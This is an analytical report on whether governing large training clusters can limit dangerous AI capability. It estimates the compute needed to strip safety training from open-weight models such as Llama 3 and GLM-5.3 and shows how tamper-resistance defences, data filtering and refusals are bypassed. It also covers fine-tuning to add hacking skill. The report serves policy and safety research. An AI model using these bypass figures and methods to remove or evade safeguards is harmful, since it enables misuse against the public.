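# Low-Compute Routes to Dangerous AI Capability and the Limits of Governing Large Training Clusters

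## Why does chip governance aim at large training runs?

Compute governance, or chip governance, means steering artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" is computing power, which for modern AI comes mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train.

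Most chip governance policies rest on the idea that an AI model capable of serious harm needs a huge training run, that such a run needs a large cluster of chips, and that a government can find and control a large cluster. The more of a strong model's ability people can get without paying for a huge run of their own, the less well this idea holds.

### The stages of a model's life

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a comparatively small program that uses them. The learned values of the parameters are usually called weights. Anyone who has the weights file can run, copy and change the model. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight models. Others keep it on their own servers and sell access, so customers see only the model's outputs.

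GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is a useful example because its makers published the relevant figures. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) describes a sequence that is now fairly standard, starting with pretraining. The model reads a very large body of general text and code in chunks called tokens (a word or part of a word) and tries to predict each next token, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights after each batch of errors. GLM-5 went through a corpus of 27 trillion tokens this way. A shorter phase then taught it to handle longer documents, which brought the total for the base model to 28.5 trillion.

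Everything after that is post-training. GLM-5 was first trained on example answers, then went through three rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results. Post-training also includes safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model on a much smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

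Post-training has usually used much less compute than pretraining. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining compute. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Those figures are from 2024, and three successive rounds of reinforcement learning may well use a larger share.

Inference is the use of a finished model to produce output from an input, one token at a time. Running a single copy takes little hardware compared with a training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives a rough guess of a few dozen chips. Serving millions of users takes many copies, though, and the paper cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

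### The argument for controlling hardware

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, make the fullest case for aiming chip governance at large training runs. Their argument starts from the fact that more compute has reliably made better models. A model's error at predicting text falls smoothly, roughly along a power law, as developers add parameters, data and training compute. Developers have acted on these regularities, known as scaling laws. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips and wiring them together. This is why frontier training happens in large clusters.

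Scaling laws predict a model's error on its training task much better than they predict when it will gain a particular ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and those abilities can appear suddenly. Heim and Koessler accept this, so they treat training compute as a first filter, an easy way to pick out the models that deserve closer testing.

The other half of the argument is that hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling. The largest data centres draw over 100 megawatts, and researchers put the number of that size at only about 140 worldwide in 2023. Buildings like these need permits and power lines, and most of them show up on satellite images. Chips are also easy to count, two people cannot use the same one at full capacity at once, and an owner can shut a user out by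 cutting the connection. Data and algorithms have none of these properties. Once somebody has downloaded a paper or a dataset, they can copy it for free. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

The supply of advanced AI chips also depends on very few firms. Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch firm ASML was the only supplier of the lithography machines TSMC used to make them. These market positions are from 2020 to 2023 and may have changed since.

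Governments normally regulate the use of a product rather than its manufacture, so one could object to regulating training. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on use as well, but they doubt that such rules would be enough. A copy of a model runs on so little hardware that nobody could reliably find every copy, especially after a leak or a theft. Some harms also don't depend on how much a model is used. They give the example of a model that helps design a new pathogen. The model might need to run only once, and the design could then be sent anywhere.

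Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs and outputs of AI development by how easily a government could control them. Compute scores high on every property, while a trained model scores low on detectability and quantifiability and only medium on excludability. The training run is therefore the easiest stage to notice, which is a good reason to act before a model exists. The central problem for this approach is that training produces a file, which is harder to control.

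### Three things the argument might establish

When supporters of compute governance say that it works, they might mean that it decides who reaches a new capability first, that it delays everyone else, or that it limits how widely people can use the capability once it exists.

The most careful support for the claim that the biggest spenders will reach dangerous capabilities first comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). In its model, performance depends on a developer's budget, how much computation a dollar buys, and how efficiently algorithms use that computation. As the last two improve over time, any given level of performance gets cheaper, which the paper calls the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Any given budget also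 buys more performance, so the biggest spenders stay ahead even as their old results become commonplace. New dangerous capabilities should therefore appear in their models first, and a regulator who watches those few companies would get the earliest warning available.

If a task has a ceiling past which extra performance stops mattering, however, the leader's advantage shrinks and smaller actors catch up. Some dangerous capabilities could have such a ceiling, since a model only needs to be good enough to cause harm.

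Denying someone chips raises the price of reaching a given level of performance, but progress in hardware and algorithms keeps lowering that price. Because of this access effect, chip governance has the more modest aim of delay rather than prevention. The delay gives others time to find the dangerous capability, assess it and prepare defences. This assumes that latecomers must repeat the expensive training run. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a leader that releases its weights lets others past the compute barrier, and that the release cannot be undone.

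Serving a popular model takes thousands of chips in data centres, so control over chips should limit how many people one operator can serve. Published weights let people avoid this limit too. Sastry and colleagues point out that wide use needs a lot of compute in total, but no one owner has to hold it, because many individuals can each download a model and run it on their own machines. Limiting volume also does little against a user who needs only a few harmful answers.

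These claims can fail separately. If someone found a way to add a dangerous skill to a published model with little compute, that would greatly weaken the claim about delay, but the largest developers might still be the first to reach new capabilities.

### The main tools

Training-compute thresholds place duties on a developer once a model's training passes a set amount of computation, which is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in US state laws such as California's. Export controls, chiefly the American rules of October 2022 and October 2023, restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Reporting rules require owners of large clusters to tell the government where the clusters are and how powerful they are. US Executive Order 14110 did this for clusters above 10^20 operations per second from 2023 until it was revoked in January 2025. Hardware-enabled mechanisms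 are functions built into a chip or server that report, limit or license its use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the most ambitious of them, a tamper-resistant meter on the chip, as still in need of research.

### How to count compute

The unit for training is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single multiplication or addition of the kind that chips do trillions of times a second. For language models there is a simple approximation:

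training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six operations per parameter per token come from the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, works through the count. To process one token, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Training must also calculate how the error would change if the weights changed, and how it would change if the inputs to each layer changed, so that the correction can pass back to earlier layers. Each of these calculations is another matrix multiplication of the same size, so together they add four operations per parameter, for a total of six.

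Running a finished model needs only the forward part:

inference FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The formula uses active parameters because many recent models, including GLM-5, have a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains many parallel blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active for any given token. Using the total would overstate its training compute more than eighteenfold.

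The other method calculates compute from hardware use. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) multiplies the number of chips by their running time in seconds, their peak speed, and their utilisation, the fraction of that peak they achieve. Its worked examples use a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation for an H100, so one GPU-hour (one chip running for an hour) comes to about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. The older A100, with a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second, comes to about 5.4 × 10^17 FLOP at the same utilisation.

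Utilisation is the weakest part of a compute estimate. Heim and Koessler calculate that an A100 running for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, assuming peak speed throughout. At 50% utilisation, that figure would halve. The Commission lets developers choose their own method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Outsiders' estimates are likely to be rougher, so only large differences between them mean much.

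### A baseline: GLM-5

With the GLM-5 Team's token counts the sum is short:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Pretraining GLM-5 took roughly 6.5 to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, an estimate from published inputs that is probably low. The formula omits attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in its input. Attention takes little compute for short texts, but in an ordinary design it accounts for most of the compute once the input is longer than about eight times the model's internal width, or roughly 64,000 tokens for a large model. GLM-5's later training used inputs of up to 200,000 tokens. That phase was a small part of the total, and Zhipu used a less compute-intensive form of attention for some of it, so the correction should be modest. The estimate also excludes post-training and any abandoned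 runs.

Converted to H100s at 50% utilisation (whatever chips Zhipu in fact used), the main quantities compare as follows.

| Amount of compute | FLOP | H100 GPU-hours | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of GLM-5's pretraining | 6.5–6.8 × 10^22 | 36,000–38,000 | about 17 |
| GLM-5's pretraining | 6.5–6.8 × 10^24 | 3.6–3.8 million | about 1,700–1,800 |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 5.6 million | about 2,600 |
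| US state-law threshold | 10^26 | 56 million | about 26,000 |

The lower rows show the kind of training run that chip governance targets, in which thousands or tens of thousands of chips work together for months. The top row shows a typical fine-tuning run, based on Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure. It uses seventeen chips, which would not attract attention.

When Zhipu released GLM-5, it had the highest score of any open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, yet its pretraining used only about two-thirds of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold. The model could still exceed the threshold, because the Commission also counts post-training compute.

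Inference for the same model takes about 8 × 10^10 FLOP per token. A million tokens, the length of several long novels, takes 8 × 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 at 50% utilisation could do in under three minutes. Real systems run slower, because a chip that generates text token by token spends much of its time waiting for memory. It would take more than 80 trillion tokens to use as much compute as GLM-5's pretraining did.

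### The low-compute routes

Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that current rules attach to training compute while capability increasingly comes from elsewhere. The paper calls the proposition that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", which is too strong if it means that large runs no longer matter. But it is right that a developer or a thief can now add to what a model does, or copy it, for far less than the original run cost. The four main ways to do this, here called the low-compute routes, all rely on a source model, which is a pretrained model that someone starts from or copies.

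Safety-training removal undoes a published or stolen model's training to refuse harmful requests. Further training fine-tunes an existing model on chosen data or tasks to improve a particular ability. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains some of the stronger model's ability. Inference scaling leaves the weights unchanged and uses more compute on each task at run time, for instance by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many attempts and keeping the best.

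## How much compute does it take to remove a model's safety training?

Anyone with a model's weights can try to remove its safety training, and doing so takes a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

### Why removal is cheap

A model learns chemistry, programming and many other subjects during pretraining. In safety training, the developer gives it harmful requests and rewards it for declining them, adjusting its weights until it declines reliably. This process need not remove the model's knowledge of chemistry, which the developer usually wants to keep because it also helps the model answer students' homework questions.

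In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford argue that training after pretraining struggles to change a model's stored knowledge deeply enough to stop someone from restoring it. They quote an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. An attacker therefore has the small task of reversing a change in behaviour. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) similarly argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers who fine-tune a model are often only removing its refusals, because it already gained the harmful knowledge in pretraining.

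Safety training also takes the developer much more resources than an attacker needs to undo it. Volkov (2024) points out in *Badllama 3* that Meta employed hundreds of people to rate its models' answers, and he removed the resulting safety training in under an hour on one chip. He adds that most open-weight models at the time had no safety training to remove.

### What it has cost

Volkov, who worked at the research group Palisade Research, estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed to remove safety training from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. In his own tests on Llama 3, Meta's family of open-weight models, the process took five minutes on a single A100 GPU for the 8-billion-parameter model and 45 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter model. Newer methods were three to five times faster, and he expected the compute needed to fall by another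 factor of two to ten in 2025.

The most detailed figure for 2026 is much higher. It comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, on an open-weight model that Zhipu released in August 2026. Anthropic tested how easily an attacker could get past GLM-5.3's refusals, and for one test it removed the refusals from a copy of the model. Press accounts of the report say the removal took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or $4,400 at $2 per GPU-hour. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites a footnote in the report with an estimate that a team with previous experience would need closer to 600 GPU-hours, or about $1,200.

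Vonk attributes the 2,200 GPU-hours to the full GLM-5.3, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* attributes them to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version. If Tom's Hardware is right, the full model would probably need more compute.

| Model | GPU-hours | Approximate FLOP | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters (2024) | 0.08 | 4.5 × 10^16 | under $0.50 |
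| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters (2024) | 0.75 | 4 × 10^17 | under $2.50 |
| GLM-5.3 or GLM-5.3-Flash (2026), experienced team, estimate | 600 | 1.1 × 10^21 | about $1,200 |
| GLM-5.3 or GLM-5.3-Flash (2026), as carried out | 2,200 | 3.9 × 10^21 | about $4,400 |

The FLOP column assumes 50% utilisation throughout. It also assumes that Anthropic used H100s, since neither account names the chip.

Measured this way, the 2026 job took nearly 10,000 times as much compute as Volkov's 45-minute run. That ratio doesn't measure how much harder removal has become, because Volkov timed a single finished run, whereas the gap between 2,200 and 600 GPU-hours suggests that Anthropic's total included a good deal of trial and error. The 2026 model is also several times larger. Zhipu may have made the refusals harder to remove as well. According to Vonk, the company says it held the weights back for two weeks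 after the model's launch to finish safety evaluation and hardening. Nobody has published a comparison that separates these causes. The figures do show that the steady fall in removal time that Volkov described, down to minutes, doesn't automatically carry over to the largest models.

The compute and cost are still very small next to pretraining. The best comparison is GLM-5, which is about the same size as the later GLM-5.2, according to Tom's Hardware. The 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP is about 0.06% of the 6.5 to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP used to pretrain GLM-5. At the same hourly price, pretraining GLM-5 would cost more than $7 million, compared with $4,400.

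The model that Anthropic altered may have been smaller than GLM-5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions released weights of 320 billion parameters. If pretraining compute shrank in proportion, removing the safety training would have taken about 0.14% of it. If the real cost for the full model were ten times what the press reported, removal would have taken about 0.6% of GLM-5's pretraining compute, still below the 1% that Heim and Koessler gave for typical fine-tuning.

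A single eight-GPU server, which anyone can rent, would supply 2,200 GPU-hours in eleven and a half days.

Most people who want such a model don't have to pay even that, because one person can do the work and upload the result for everyone else. Volkov reports that a good modified version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 appeared publicly after 20 days. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, according to Vonk, and some companies host such models for paying customers. Tom's Hardware argues that renting the machines to run a model of this size costs more than removing its safety training, which is probably true for anyone who plans to use it heavily.

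### What changes and what stays the same

Before the change, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, about as often as Anthropic's own models. Afterwards it refused between 2% and 12%, according to Vonk. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives refusal rates of about 3% and 2% on two of the three sets of requests that Anthropic used, and Tom's Hardware gives 6% for the full model and 14% for Flash. The figures for the full model would be consistent if it refused 12% of the third set, because the average of 2%, 3% and 12% is just under 6%.

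The model lost little ability in the process. Vonk reports no drop on science questions, and Kumari describes general scientific ability as broadly similar. Volkov found the same with Llama 3 on exam-style multiple-choice tests. These checks are fairly narrow, however. A model could keep its score on short questions and still get worse at work that takes hundreds of steps, where small errors add up.

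Volkov points out that refusal rates usually count only whether a model attempts an answer, so a model that replied to everything with gibberish would be scored as completely unsafe. A fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 6% means that the model now tries to help with almost any request. How useful its help is depends on what the model can do.

For some purposes an attacker doesn't need to alter the weights. Anthropic also tried two ways of getting past GLM-5.3's refusals without changing the weights, and in simulated attacks they worked 64% and 92% of the time. These methods need almost no compute beyond what it takes to run the model. Altering the weights took 2,200 GPU-hours but was more reliable, and the altered version complied in every trial.

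Vonk observes that Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, since it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. But one company's motives can't explain the pattern, because Volkov reached the same conclusion about a different developer's models two years earlier, and academic groups have repeatedly done so too.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. FAR.AI tested two families of open-weight models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 (from the Chinese company Alibaba), at sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and measured their biochemical and cyber capabilities, refusal rates and output quality. The gap was wider in larger models.

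This is likely because a small model has little dangerous knowledge, so it does poorly on the test whether or not it refuses. A large model has much more, but none of it shows up in the test while the model's refusals work. An attacker therefore gains more by removing the safety training from a larger model.

Removing safety training adds no capability, so an attacker who relies on it alone is limited to what the best weights they can obtain can already do. When Anthropic's researchers stripped the refusals from GLM-5.3, they got a willing version of a model that already came close to their own company's Claude Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. With a weaker model, the same $4,400 would have bought much less. The largest developers therefore keep whatever lead they have over published models. The US government's testing centre put their lead over GLM-5.3 at about four months on cyber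 tasks.

### Defences that try to survive tampering

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can try to make its refusals harder to remove. Researchers call this tamper resistance and usually measure it by the number of training steps needed to undo it, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Most attempts take place after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the earlier work and concluded that attackers could consistently undo such defences within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

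Two prominent methods of protecting safety training assume that the attacker will train the model further. One simulates such attacks while the developer is still training the model and penalises any loss of refusals, so that the model should keep refusing after a real attack. The other ties harmful and harmless abilities together, so that training the model towards harm also damages its general ability and makes it useless.

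Kuo and colleagues tested well-known, low-compute attacks that involve no training on defended models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Before the attacks, harmful requests mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. Afterwards, they succeeded between 16% and 96% of the time, depending on the defence, the model and the set of requests. The method that simulates attacks held up much better than the one that damages the model, but it still failed often enough that a determined user would get answers. The researchers attribute these failures to both defences leaving the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place and guarding only one way of reaching it.

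Their own improvement, which adds one of the low-compute attacks to the defensive training, reduced attack success rates by only 10% to 20%. The defences also generally made the models worse at following ordinary instructions. A developer who competes on quality has little reason to accept that for partial protection.

A third approach, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues found that it suppressed dangerous knowledge about as well as any other post-training method before any further training. But it quickly stopped working once they trained the model further, even on harmless text unrelated to the dangerous subject. A company that trained such a model on its own documents could accidentally disable the safeguard.

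### Leaving the knowledge out

If safety training fails because the model still has the dangerous knowledge, the developer could keep the model from learning it in the first place by filtering the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* is a careful test of this method.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents using a list of keywords, and in some versions a small classifier then checked whether the flagged documents were a concern. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of the keywords to need this check, so the classifier used less than 1% of the compute that training took. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents.

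The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge showed no clear loss.

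More importantly, the researchers tested whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. They trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text on the subject, over 10,000 steps. The models' resistance to this training lasted more than ten times longer than that of models with post-training defences.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the attack used little compute in absolute terms. It took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost about $130 at the rental price that Tom's Hardware quotes. It used about one token for every 1,800 in the model's original training. Anyone able to run 100 training steps can run thousands more for little extra money, so the compute requirement alone wouldn't stop them for long.

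Data might be a bigger obstacle to an attacker than compute. The questions and documents that the researchers used had cost their original makers more than $200,000, and experts had chosen them because they were fairly safe to publish. Collecting dangerous text of the same quality would take scarce expertise. If this is right, filtering means that an attacker needs considerable data and expert help as well as a trivial amount of compute, and chip controls don't limit access to data or experts. How much data an attacker would need is still unknown.

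An attacker can also get round filtering without any training, because a model can use information in its input even if it never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard to answer unaided but trivial with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking helped, since models with that defence often failed to use the abstract. But when the researchers combined further training with the supplied abstract, every defence they tried failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

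They suggest that this matters less than it seems, because a person who can find the right document could read it. That reply is fair when the danger lies in a single fact, but weaker when the model explains a difficult paper to someone without training or connects twenty of them. A filtered model might still do both well if it is good at reasoning in general.

Filtering probably doesn't work for every kind of danger either. Other groups that filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues compared those findings with their own, and suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents, and fails on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Hacking is hard to filter out because much of the skill is ordinary programming and debugging, which a developer could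 hardly remove and still sell a coding assistant. So filtering might help a lot with biology and rather little with the hacking abilities that made GLM-5.3 alarming.

All this evidence comes from small models. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on the biology test, and none of the models was competitive with others of similar size. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains. The researchers also note that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist.

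Even so, filtering is the only one of these defences that changes what the attacker can get. Only the developer can apply it, and must do so before pretraining begins. A government that wanted filtering would have to deal with the companies that do large pretraining runs, which is an argument for continuing to watch them.

### Safeguards outside the model

Users of a closed model can't edit out its refusals because they never receive the weights. The developer can also run separate programs that check what users send and what the model produces, and can block accounts that keep asking for something dangerous. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against safeguarded Claude models.

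O'Brien and colleagues expect that classifiers on a model's input can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks but are unlikely to prevent all of them. When someone finds a way past these outside checks, the host can change the filter the same day for every user, whereas Zhipu can't recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. But the checks stay on the host's servers, so anyone who took the weights would get a model with only its built-in refusals.

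Filtering could also help here. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a host could serve a model trained on filtered data and connect it to a database of the removed material only for trusted users. A verified virologist would get full answers, while everyone else would get a model that wasn't trained on the subject.

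## How much dangerous capability can further training add to an existing model?

Removing a model's refusals doesn't change its abilities, but training it further on a dangerous subject might improve them. In 2026 a Chinese developer published strong evidence that further training can have this effect, but not that it can do so with little compute.

### Unlocking knowledge and adding skill

Further training can bring out knowledge that a model picked up in pretraining but rarely shows, perhaps because it refuses, answers vaguely or misjudges what kind of answer the user wants. It can also add skill, so that the model completes tasks it would have failed before, even if it had been willing and the user had phrased the request well.

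If further training only unlocked knowledge the model already had, the pretraining run would limit what anyone could later do with the weights, and controlling large runs would control that limit. But if further training adds skill, that limit can rise long after the large run has finished.

Testers can't easily tell from a score whether further training added a skill or brought out one the model already had. A model that scores zero on a hacking test may lack the skill, it may have refused, or the testers may have set up the software badly. To show that training added the skill, testers need evidence that the original model tried and failed.

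The simpler method, supervised fine-tuning, works like pretraining, except that the text consists of requests paired with good responses. A million examples of 1,000 tokens each make a billion tokens. For a model with GLM-5's 40 billion active parameters, that comes to

6 × (40 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

or about 135 GPU-hours on H100s at 50% utilisation. The compute would cost under $300 at $2 per hour. The examples are the expensive part, because somebody has to write them or find them, and a model that learns by imitation usually gets little further than whoever produced them.

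Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to check the results, but no worked solutions. The developer builds an environment, which is a contained computer system with a goal, some tools and a program that scores the outcome. The model attempts the same task many times. In the simplest version of the method, the training program then changes the weights after each attempt according to

change in weights ∝ (score − average score) × (direction that makes this attempt more likely)

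Suppose the model tries a task 64 times and succeeds four times. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is about 0.06. Training weights each attempt by its score minus this average, so it makes each successful attempt more likely, with a weight of about +0.94, and each failed one less likely, with a weight of about −0.06. After enough rounds the model succeeds more often, and the developer can move on to harder tasks.

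Reinforcement learning can raise a model's skill without a new pretraining run because nobody has to know the solution in advance. The model can also learn habits that are rare in ordinary text. People tend to publish finished programs without the hours of failed attempts, so pretraining data contains few records of someone noticing a mistake at step 40 and recovering from it. Reinforcement learning environments produce many such records.

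If all 64 attempts fail, though, every score equals the average and the weights don't change. The source model must already succeed occasionally, or the developer must supply easier tasks that lead up to the hard one. The method also needs a checker that is fast, automatic and hard to fool. Hacking suits it well, since a computer can run an attack and check within seconds whether it worked.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

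Before deciding to release its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning, in which researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning in an environment where the model could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a specially prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

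The trained versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" in both subjects on its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal scale of dangerous capability. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might marginally raise the biological capability available from open-weight models but did not substantially advance it.

This is some evidence of a limit on how much capability further training can add. OpenAI's team had inside knowledge of the model and the resources of one of the world's best-equipped laboratories, and it pushed hard without reaching the level of a model that the company already considered safe enough to sell. But the experiment shows only what one team managed with the data and methods it had at the time. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss can try again with better methods. OpenAI also had a reason to be satisfied with a reassuring answer, because it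 wanted to release the model and the results contributed to its decision to go ahead.

The comparison with other open-weight models measures only added risk. A developer can pass that test while the absolute level of risk keeps rising, as long as someone else has already published a model that is about as capable.

### What further training has shown in biology

The gpt-oss study is also the most direct test of whether reinforcement learning adds dangerous biological skill to a published model, and the reported gain was small. Part of the reason may be that training needs millions of scores, while a laboratory procedure takes days or weeks to test. A developer therefore has to rely on questions with known answers or on a grader's opinion of a written plan. Training on either could improve a model's answers a good deal without improving what a person could do with them in a laboratory.

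*Deep Ignorance* showed that fine-tuning small language models on text can restore biological knowledge that their developers left out. There is similar evidence for genome models, which learn to predict DNA sequences as language models predict text. As a precaution, the developers of Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its pretraining data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning on some of the missing material partly recovered the model's ability to make predictions about these viruses. The study measured prediction and didn't show that the model could design anything that works. In biology, then, fine-tuning has been good at restoring what developers removed, but there is little public evidence that it has taken a model past the level of its unfiltered equivalents.

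### A new model from an old base

The evidence on hacking is much stronger. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Its model card for the newer model, *GLM-5.3*, states that the two share the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". The download page lists 753 billion parameters, about the same as GLM-5. (The 320 billion that DeepLearning.AI mentioned are therefore probably those of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.)

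Two models with one pretraining run between them make a useful natural experiment, because pretraining can't explain any difference in their scores. Zhipu reported these results:

| Test | What the model must do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (1,507 tasks) | find known flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (41 tasks) | turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% |
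| ExploitGym, two-hour limit (869 tasks) | build working attacks | 29 solved | 105 solved |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | the same | 39 solved | 130 solved |
| DeepSWE | carry out software engineering tasks | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | answer expert academic questions | 54.7% | 62.5% |

The score for finding flaws rose by seven points, while the scores for turning flaws into attacks more than doubled. Building an attack usually takes many dependent steps, any of which can fail, so practice in an environment should help most there. The model also improved at ordinary programming and, by less, at academic questions. It still solved only 105 tasks, or 12% of ExploitGym, while the two strongest American models in Zhipu's comparison solved 181 and 216 in the same time.

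According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Zhipu specifically trained its model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Zhipu nevertheless calls the model's cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as the company scaled up post-training. The company may have trained for one part of the skill and been surprised at how much of the rest followed. It has published nothing that would show how much of the skill was trained directly and how much was a by-product. If hacking skill is mostly a by-product of general programming practice, every company that improves its coding assistant will produce some.

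Zhipu also claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, Axios reports. Such counts depend on how much people have checked them. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the paper that introduced CyberGym, in which human review of 759 crashes confirmed nine new flaws.

### Did the gain hold up in outside tests?

Japan's AI Safety Institute repeated the ExploitBench comparison and published the results on 30 October. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), describes the work. The model submits attack code to a grading tool, which runs it and awards up to 16 points according to how much control the code gains. GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points, GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37, and Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model included for comparison, averaged 5.22. GLM-5.3's average is 52% of the maximum,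 close to the 54.4% that Zhipu reported.

GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of control on eight of the 41 tasks, and GLM-5.2 reached it on none. Refusals can't explain why the older model got no further, because it had earned at least partial credit on 37 tasks in an earlier run. This is one of the clearest public examples of added skill.

The institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, far below its predecessor, because it never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings that controlled how the test software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it and whether the software explicitly turned on reasoning mode, and the average rose almost fourteenfold. An attacker who runs the model on their own hardware can keep adjusting such settings indefinitely, and the institute warns that a low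 score doesn't prove an open-weight model lacks an ability.

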